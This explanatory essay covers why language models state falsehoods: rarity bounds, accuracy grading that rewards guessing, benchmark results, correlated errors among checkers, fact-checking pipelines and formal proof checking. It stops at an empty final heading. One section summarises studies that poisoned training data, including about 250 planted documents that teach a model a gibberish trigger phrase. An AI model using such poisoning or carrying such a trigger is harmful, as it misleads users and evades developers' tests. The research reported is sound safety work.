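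Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, language models will inevitably get some facts wrong because those facts are rare in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model, one that has only been pretrained, to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

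The reasoning starts from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of somebody's birthday, and 20 million of them are the only statement about that person. If we delete one statement at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the remaining text no longer contains that person's birthday. A new statement from the same sources is in almost the same position as the deleted one, so there is also about a 20 per cent chance that it gives the birthday of somebody whose birthday is not in the training text.

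If the model gives a date for such a person, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so nearly all of that 20 per cent turns into errors. A model could memorise the birthdays of all 20 million people who appear once and still make these errors, because that number is only used to estimate how many other birthdays are missing.

"At least about a fifth" leaves out some corrections. If s is the share of statements that are the only one about their subject, N is the number of statements and each question has W possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent

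error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, W is 364. The table shows the lowest possible error rate when s is 20 per cent and δ is zero.

| Statements in the training text | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

The bound is also close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above s.

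The result depends on several assumptions:

- The facts follow no pattern, so that knowing other people's birthdays is no help with this one. The year in which a book came out is different, because its subject and publisher give some clue.
- The model is calibrated. Among the answers it rates as fairly likely, this requires only that their total probability matches how often they occur in text like the training text.
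- People ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. If users ask mostly about celebrities, the error rate will be lower.
- The training text contains no errors, and there is only one way to write each fact. Dropping either of these would probably increase the error rate.

Calibration is a reasonable assumption for base models, because pretraining pushes their probabilities towards the proportions in the training text. Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns tested the theory in 2025 and found that errors increased with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They also found that repeating some training examples, which makes a model less calibrated, reduced its errors.

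A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because the training text contains far fewer such replies. The bound therefore does not apply to post-trained models, since developers can change these models' calibration.

### From checking statements to producing them

Rarity is one case of a more general result in the 2025 paper, which relates producing true statements to recognising them. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then set the model a test. Half the statements in it are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The model passes a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let m be the share of statements it classifies wrongly. Then

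error rate when producing statements ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Let a be the share of valid text that the model rejects, and b the share of errors that it passes. Each makes up half of the test, so m = (a + b)/2 and 2m = a + b.
2. The model gives every error it passes a probability above 1/|E|. Together, these errors therefore make up at least b of what it produces.
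3. If the model is calibrated, the statements it rejects make up about as much of its own output as of valid text, which is a, give or take δ. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least a − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors.
4. Adding the errors from steps 2 and 3 gives the result.

For example, a model may have no information about one person's birthday because it is missing from the training text. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It therefore classifies every error in the test correctly and every valid statement incorrectly, which makes m equal to one half. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The true rate is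 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7 per cent.

The argument holds even if the training text contains no false sentences. People often state birthdays, so a calibrated model that does not know a particular person's birthday will still tend to produce a date.

The link to classification also helps explain which errors to expect. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn from other words. Errors are more likely on arbitrary facts, which follow no such pattern. Other errors don't come from missing data. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out in written reasoning, counts the letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues take this to suggest that R1 is a better model for the task, assuming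 the two had similar training data.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and it does reduce errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes the remaining errors to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests the paper examines, nine use this grading, and the tenth gives "I don't know" only partial credit.

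*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

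Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3.

This is above zero only if p is more than 75 per cent. In general, for a threshold of t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t). (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75 per cent as 2, but this is a misprint, since its own formula gives 3.)

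| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the answer will be used. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. A model given the penalty can guess at a pub quiz question but decline to guess a lift's capacity limit.

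The researchers tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. First they tested a simple way of reducing errors, in which a model answers a question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, this reduced both wrong and correct answers in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method beat the unmodified model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

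Kalai and colleagues report that all four unmodified models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error. The models would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. Stating the penalty made them decline more often, but not nearly often enough.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage a developer from adopting a useful method, but measuring how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from such scores would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Some grading has changed. Artificial Analysis' widely followed index of model ability now gives a weight of 10 per cent to factual accuracy and a further 5 per cent to avoiding wrong answers on questions a model cannot answer correctly, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

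### Are such errors inevitable?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. For example, a program that answers only from a table of known answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim to prove the opposite. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the true answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number, so every model is wrong at least once.

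The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Mohsin and colleagues prove that no model can answer every possible question correctly, but they count "I don't know" as a failure. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model cannot find the answers to some questions, and require only that it not state a falsehood. The proof also relies on correct answers chosen to make each model in turn fail, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a model will be wrong about birthdays.

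### Errors about facts a model knows

Missing facts do not cause every error. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found many cases in which a model could state the relevant facts but still answered incorrectly. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The correct answer is then Fermi, but a model may still answer Einstein because so much text links him with relativity.

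Eight versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had error rates from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent on 2,925 such questions when shown only the candidates' names. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately, and many errors remained even when a model answered these questions correctly.

Another 500 questions were about everyday choices and required no specialist knowledge. One example of the problem is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because people usually walk such short distances, even though the car has to be there. The error rate on the 500 questions was 3.6 per cent for Gemini, 8.8 per cent for GPT, 16.2 per cent for Claude and 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek.

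Training data still contributes to these errors, but through common associations rather than missing facts. Hu and colleagues offer a theorem that models follow the more common association if it appears sufficiently more often in the training text. However, the theorem assumes that once the prompt has named two candidates, nothing else in it changes their relative probability. This is close to assuming that the model ignores the deciding clue, which is what needed explaining. The experiments are better evidence, but the researchers designed the questions to induce errors, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary use.

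These results are consistent with the once-seen bound but limit what it can explain. The bound is a minimum, and it concerns facts for which the model has no evidence. More documents about Fermi would not necessarily help a model that has already learned what Fermi did.

### Outdated and missing text

The bound assumes that all training text is true, but some of it was true only when somebody wrote it. A change that comes too late for the training data, such as a renamed capital, can cause errors. Changes shortly before the data end can also cause errors, because people have had little time to write about them. If a museum appointed a new director a month before the data end, ten pages may name her and 400 her predecessor. Dates in the text can help a model choose the newer name, but it has far fewer examples of that name to learn from.

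Mohsin and colleagues include outdated facts among the causes of hallucination, and say that more than 50 per cent of facts are out of date after six months. This cannot be a general rate, since most dates of birth and chemical formulas do not change, though it may be true of prices or league tables.

Some subjects have little reliable text about them, old or new. A model's answers then depend on whether other text fills the gap. When there is almost none, its answers tend to vary. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Three chatbots gave three different wrong expansions of the acronym "PGGB", including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Repeating the question or asking another model will often expose such errors.

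When most of the text on a subject is unreliable, as with the miracle cure written about mainly by its sellers, different models can learn the same wrong answer. Repeating the question may well produce the same claim, and the method of answering twice and declining if the answers differ would then miss the error.

### Planted falsehoods

Some people write false text to influence models. Where little has been written about a subject, a small amount of such text can account for much of what a model learns about it.

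In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Daniel Alber and colleagues measured how false claims in training text affect a model's medical answers. When false claims about vaccines made up 0.001 per cent of the training text, or one million tokens in 100 billion, the model produced 4.8 per cent more harmful content. The models trained on false claims did about as well as the others on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

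In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could teach a model to output gibberish after a particular phrase. The effect was similar in models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger model had trained on far more text. This suggests that the number of planted documents can matter more than their share of the training data. But replacing a well-documented fact with a false one may be harder, because the training data would also contain true text about the same thing.

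Neither study shows how many planted falsehoods have reached commercial models. The 4.8 per cent figure is an increase relative to a model without the planted text, and does not mean that 4.8 per cent of all answers became harmful.

### Machine-written text

Language models have written a growing share of the text on the web. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that machines wrote about half of newly published articles. The estimate depends on software that makes mistakes in detecting machine-written text. Many of these articles have few readers, but programs that collect training text may still collect them.

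Text written by chatbots can add false information to training data where there was previously none. Suppose a chatbot invents a birthday for a village head teacher and a website publishes it. If a later model is trained on that page, the only birthday for her in its training data will be the invented one. If other sites copy the page, the false date will appear several times.

Rare facts can also disappear when models are trained on text written by other models. If a model has learned a fact that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 texts, and it writes 1,000 new texts in the same proportions, the probability that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For a fact that occurs in 1 of every 100 texts, the probability is about 0.004 per cent. A model trained only on the new texts cannot learn a fact that they leave out, and more facts are lost in the next round.

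Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a series of small models, each on text generated by the previous one, and found that uncommon content disappeared first and that later models produced nonsense. They called this model collapse. In practice, however, machine-written text adds to human text and does not replace it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models did not collapse when they kept the original text and added the machine-written text to it.

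Developers also produce training text on purpose, which can help models learn rare facts. Rewriting a reliable document in twenty ways gives a model more chances to learn its contents. Rewriting doesn't check whether the document is accurate, so the benefit depends on choosing accurate documents.

### What current models know

To measure what a model has learned, developers can give it a closed-book test, with no access to documents or search. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers kept only those that were hard for leading models.

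The instructions tell the model that declining is better than a wrong answer. Another model then grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is wrong. The test yields three main figures:

- accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly;
- the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that it does not answer correctly;
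- the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

Accuracy has risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for a newer version from October 2026, with 3,000 questions. The table lists models in order of release, and some of its figures are calculated from others.

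| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Scores on the two versions of the benchmark are not directly comparable. But the newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is probably larger than it looks.

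For most of this period, models became more accurate but did not guess less often. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was about 14 points more accurate than the previous leader, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports, but its hallucination rate was 88 per cent. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its lead mainly to higher accuracy. Among models with public weights, accuracy tends to rise with size, as expected if larger models can store more rare facts.

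Claude Fable 5.1 guessed more than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the model's accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.2 per cent and its hallucination rate from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 22.0 to 23.8 per cent of all questions, offsetting the gain in accuracy.

Some newer models guess less. Fable 5.2 gives more correct answers than Fable 5.1 and about half as many wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current test, at 4 per cent, but the third lowest, at 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it declines to answer when it does not know.

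The hallucination rate can also rise without the model making more errors. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, the rate becomes 20 out of 30, or 67 per cent. The percentage of all questions answered wrongly is therefore also worth checking, since it stays at 20 in this example.

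SimpleQA Verified, which Google researchers released in September 2025, is a corrected selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro led at first with 55.6, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 72.1 two months later. The score, called F1, combines the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with the share of its attempts that are correct:

F1 = 2 × correct answers / (attempts + questions).

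One more attempt adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction and an average of 2p to the top, where p is the probability that the answer is right. Guessing therefore tends to raise the score whenever p is more than half of F1. A model with an F1 of 70 benefits from guessing even when its answer has only a 36 per cent chance of being right. On AA-Omniscience's net score, a guess helps on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

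Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, released in December 2025, tests whether a model can answer factual questions from memory, find facts by searching, answer questions about images and keep to a document it has been given. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score at launch, 68.8 per cent. A model that answers well from memory can still misread a document, so neither its knowledge nor its training data can account for the whole score.

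## What would it take to verify a specific claim?

Tests of factual knowledge measure how often a model is right across thousands of questions, but a person reading one answer wants to know whether that answer is right. Suppose a model is right about 99 per cent of capitals and 40 per cent of obscure citations. It would score well on a test mostly about capitals, and a user who relied on that score when asking for an obscure citation would trust the answer far too much.

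The figure for obscure citations would be a better guide, but knowing that about 40 of every 100 such citations are right doesn't show which ones. Verifying a particular citation requires evidence that would probably have been different if the citation were wrong. Searching a library catalogue provides such evidence, because an invented article would not normally appear there.

### Five conditions for catching a mistake

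Reynolds lists five conditions a system must meet to detect and repair a new mistake. The system consists of the model and any documents, instruments, checking programs and people that can still change the result.

An invented example shows what each condition requires. A language model writes in a draft hospital note that a patient's potassium level is 4.1 millimoles per litre, which is normal. That was yesterday's result, but this morning the laboratory measured 6.4, a level that can disturb the heart's rhythm.

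- Access to the relevant facts: this morning's potassium level must be able to affect what the system receives. A link to the hospital's database is not enough if the laboratory has not yet entered the new result.
- Detection: something must compare the note with the new result. If the 6.4 is somewhere in the model's input but nothing compares it with the drafted sentence, the mistake stays.
- Independence: the check must not simply repeat the mistake. A second model that reads yesterday's chart will also approve the 4.1.
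- Attribution: the check must locate the problem well enough to guide a response. An alert that the note conflicts with the records leaves a doctor searching through a page of numbers, whereas an alert that gives both potassium results and their times shows what to change.
- Uptake: the correction must reach the note in time, before a doctor bases a prescription on it.

Reynolds illustrates a failure of uptake with a thermometer. A separate monitor correctly warns that the thermometer has drifted, but everybody ignores it. Reynolds counts these people as part of the system, so the system cannot correct itself, however good the monitor is.

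All five conditions have to hold along one connected path. A hospital may have an accurate analyser, a well-designed alert and attentive doctors, but they cannot catch this mistake if the analyser's results never reach the program that issues the alerts. The conditions also apply to one claim at a time. The same hospital system might reliably correct the potassium level in a note but have no means of checking the next sentence, which states that the patient's grandfather had a weak heart.

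The new result could be wrong too. Red blood cells contain a lot of potassium, and if they burst while a nurse is drawing blood, the reading will be too high. Running the same tube through the analyser again would guard against a momentary fault in the machine, but not against burst cells. A fresh blood sample would probably expose that problem. Whether a check is independent therefore depends on which error it is meant to catch.

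### Why independence matters

Suppose a model, the generator, gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong, and a checker accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones. The value of the check then depends on how many wrong answers the checker accepts. The table compares two checkers on 1,000 answers.

| | Accepts 10% of wrong answers | Accepts 80% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that pass | 810 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
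| Wrong answers that pass | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Share of passing answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 9.0% |

A checker's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. The checker that accepts 80 per cent of wrong answers is right 83 per cent of the time but barely reduces the error rate. A checker that accepted every answer would be right 90 per cent of the time, as often as the better checker in the table, but would remove no errors.

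The same calculation is simpler with odds. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, a the share of correct answers that pass and b the share of wrong answers that pass, then

odds that a passing answer is wrong = e/(1 − e) × b/a.

For the better checker this is 1/9 × 1/9, or one wrong answer for every 81 correct ones. Of obscure citations, 60 per cent are wrong, so the odds of error start at 3 to 2. The same checker lowers them to 1 to 6, so one in seven of the citations that pass is still wrong.

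A second check multiplies the odds by its own b/a if the two checkers' mistakes are independent. In the original example, two good checkers of this kind would leave about one wrong answer in 730. If they always accept the same wrong answers, the second check doesn't help.

A model from another company may not provide an independent check, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed existing results for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In another set of results, for 349 models, the rate of agreement was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for random choices.

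Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably choose the same wrong answer more often than by chance. But shared developers and designs also increased the agreement. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, which weakens the case for having one leading model check another.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. Using a different kind of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, another type of automatic grader. Shared training data could explain this, but so could unstated conventions in how people had graded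 the same work.

### Asking one model again and asking several

The easiest check is to ask the same model several times and take its most common answer. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) compared this with two alternatives. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and each method picked one. In the first alternative, a model scored the solutions. In the second, four models from different developers, including Qwen, each solved the problem once without seeing the others' work, and their most common answer determined which solution to pick.

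| Method | 30 competition maths problems | 674 olympiad problems | 198 graduate science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's most common answer | 36.7% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| A model scoring its own solutions | 30.0% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
| Most common answer of four models | 56.7% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| A perfect choice among the 12 | 56.7% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

Voting among different models helped a great deal in mathematics but hardly at all in science. The model did worst on all three tests when it scored its own solutions.

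Liu explains the difference by how wrong answers are distributed. In mathematics they are usually scattered, which helps the correct answer win the vote. Liu calls the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer the shared-error floor, and writes it in the simplest case as

floor = sᴹ × P(all M models are wrong),

where s is the probability that a model which is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. For example, suppose four models are all wrong on 20 per cent of questions. The floor is about 1 per cent if s is 0.5 and 13 per cent if s is 0.9. In Liu's experiments, it was zero on the competition problems, 3 per cent on the science questions and 14 per cent on a general knowledge test. All the questions that Kim and colleagues studied were multiple choice, which leaves few wrong answers to choose from and may partly explain why they found so much agreement.

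Consistent answers can also be easy to change. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a smaller Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading text to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent. For example, when asked for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the model always named Marcelo Viana until the prompt showed other AI agents agreeing on Jacob Palis.

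They found that questions about related facts better indicated how stable an answer was. When other agents in the prompt disagreed, the model's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the answers it could best support with related facts and by 28.8 points on those it could least support. A model may still give the wrong date for a person's appointment even if it answers many other questions about that person correctly.

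*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) uses a checker to examine the reasoning behind each answer when a model's samples disagree, so that a well-supported minority answer can be chosen. Running the checker only when samples disagree saves money, but it misses any question on which the model makes the same mistake every time. The paper also cites earlier findings by Huang and colleagues that language models cannot reliably find errors in their own reasoning without an outside signal.

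### What each kind of check can establish

Checks differ in what they compare an answer with, and a good result from one may leave open exactly what another would settle.

| Check | What a good result shows | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again | the model stands by its answer | one that the model makes every time |
| Comparing samples | the model gives this answer most often | one that the model makes most of the time |
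| Retrieving documents | a document supports the answer | an error in the document |
| Tracing the answer to training documents | the claim was in the training text | an error in the training text |
| Running code | the program gives this result for these inputs | a fault that appears with other inputs |
| Formal proof | the formal statement follows from the axioms | a difference between the formal and the intended statement |
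| Measurement | the instrument gives this reading for this sample | a faulty instrument or a mislabelled sample |

Of these, only a measurement can establish the patient's potassium level this morning. Retrieval can pass on the result after a laboratory has measured the level, but Reynolds mentions several ways this can fail: an out-of-date index, a passage that stops halfway through a record, and a search that matches the wording of a question but not its content. In the hospital example, the system might fetch yesterday's chart, a row of numbers without the patient's name, or a textbook passage about normal potassium levels. Reynolds calls such retrieval decorative, since it does nothing to make the answer depend on the patient's potassium level this morning.

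People can trace an answer to training documents when developers publish the training text. Finding the answer's wording in a document does not prove that the model got it from there, since a model can combine several texts or produce a common sentence by other means. If the document is wrong, the match explains the error but does not correct it. Tracing is most useful when it leads to somebody who had better evidence. For example, a statement that a water sample contained 3.2 mg of lead might lead to a report with a laboratory's name and a sample number, and the laboratory may still have the instrument's logs.

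### Checking claims against documents

Software can do part of this work. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) divides fact-checking into three stages: extracting claims, finding evidence and reaching a verdict. A language model often carries out all three.

The extraction stage splits a long answer into statements to check separately. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that a prime minister announced a $50 billion stimulus and that unemployment fell to 3.8 per cent. The announcement might be real and the unemployment figure wrong, so the program has to look for evidence about each.

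*Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for the next two stages. The program finds the five most relevant Wikipedia pages for each claim, and a language model reads the best passages and labels the claim "supported" or "not supported". Many systems then count the original statement as supported only if every part of it is, as *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) does.

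Each stage can introduce mistakes. *CREDENCE* warns that a model trying to repair a badly split sentence may create a new compound claim. *Stick to What You Know* replaced an older splitting method designed for biographies because, on other subjects, that method often extracted claims that no outside source could verify. The label "not supported" can mean either that the evidence contradicts the claim or just that five Wikipedia pages do not mention it, as is usual for a village head teacher's birthday.

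A statement passes only if every part of it is accepted, so a true statement with more parts is more likely to be rejected. If the model that judges the evidence accepts 95 per cent of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, a true statement with five parts passes 77 per cent of the time.

Some systems that search the web before answering link to the pages they used, and several tests measure whether those pages support the answer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two of them. On DRBench, a 2025 set of 100 research tasks, the share of claims supported by the cited pages ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 set of 100 tasks based on requests from users of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality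 and 68 per cent for factual accuracy. The two tests use different tasks and scoring, so the lower figures do not show that systems got worse.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant, and whether those pages supported the facts in the report. The models did well on links and relevance, and worst on the facts. When they searched more, their factual accuracy fell, but their links looked as good as before. A reader who clicks a link and finds a page on the right subject has therefore checked only what models already do well. To verify the claim, the reader has to find the sentence or figure that supports it.

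### When the sources are wrong

Even a perfect fact-checking program of this kind would establish only that its sources support a claim, not that the claim is true. A case from October 2026 illustrates the difference.

Many websites and programs protect data with elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on curves defined by equations with carefully chosen numbers. A US standard from 2000 lists several of these curves. The designers obtained one of the numbers for each curve by putting a starting value, the seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards to a seed that gives a desired result. But the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that it had tried enormous numbers of seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness.

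The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas, who worked at the NSA, made the seeds in 1997 from a joke sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that the sentence was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". A program that checked this story against published pages would have found several that reported it. Careful writers presented the story as something people remembered. Nobody had found the sentence, but there was no better account to compare the story with.

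An Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the story about the sentence. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which somebody had started with the computer's clock time.

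The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, wrote a separate program to check it. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes the procedure:

1. Start drand48 with a particular second, such as 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
2. Take its output 20 bytes at a time.
3. Try each group of 20 bytes as a seed, and discard it if it does not give a valid curve.
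4. Compare the remaining seeds with the published ones.

With this starting time, the 1,842nd group is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Five other starting times produce nine more published seeds.

A coincidence is practically impossible. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and none of the ten published seeds comes later than the 7,026th group, so there are about 440 billion candidates out of roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The chance that any of them would match a given published seed by luck is about 3 in 10³⁷. Readers can therefore be confident in this answer without knowing how often Claude is right about cryptography or how it found the answer.

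The match shows where the seeds came from, but it doesn't reveal the whole procedure. The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as appear in the standard, and Valsorda could not explain why the others are missing. Perhaps a program had a bug that rejected good seeds half the time.

Showing that the NSA did not hide a weakness in the curves takes a further argument. In 2017, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to hide one that required choosing from about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Even if the NSA could have picked any second in two years and any of the first 16 suitable seeds after it, it would have had only about 2³⁰ to choose from. This rules out their technique, and Valsorda considers that number too small for hiding any backdoor that only the NSA could use.

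The people who had repeated the story about the joke sentence had what is normally a good reason to believe it, since it came from people connected with the work. But memories change over the years, while the seeds in the standard have stayed the same since 2000.

### What a proof checker verifies

In another result from October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Verifying the proof requires no evidence about past events, and a version of it exists for the proof checker Lean. OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

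Lean requires the theorem and its proof to be written in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A mathematician who doubts the result can concentrate on whether the definitions and the final statement express the conjecture. The share of wrong proofs that pass, b in the calculation above, is close to zero. A proof that passes is no less reliable if the model produced a hundred failed proofs before it.

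Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes an older claim that shows why mathematicians want formal verification. The claim is that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, as in 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. Testing the first trillion odd numbers by computer wouldn't prove it for the rest. Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the full claim in 2013, but the initial version had problems and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. Formal verification came in November 2026.

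Formal checking also finds mistakes that human reviewers have missed. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof took mathematicians tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All the errors were minor and correctable.

Some formal statements are much easier than others to compare with the original problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's release on 6 October of papers on 372 open problems, 42 per cent of which came with a complete Lean proof. One of these concerns the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and takes its definition of the function from Mathlib, a library that many mathematicians use and check, so there is little room for a hidden mistake. Statements that rely on many new definitions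 take longer to check. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Readers also need to know which of a paper's claims the formal proof covers. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers from December about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which implies that there are no "exotic" versions of the four-dimensional sphere. Lean accepted a proof that one exists, and a single counterexample disproves the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many. The formal proof of one example does not establish the broader claim, which needs a separate proof and check.

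A proof may be verified even though nobody understands it. OpenAI calls its October manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. These groups can find out why a theorem is true and what else follows from it, which the kernel's check does not show.

### Where checking ends

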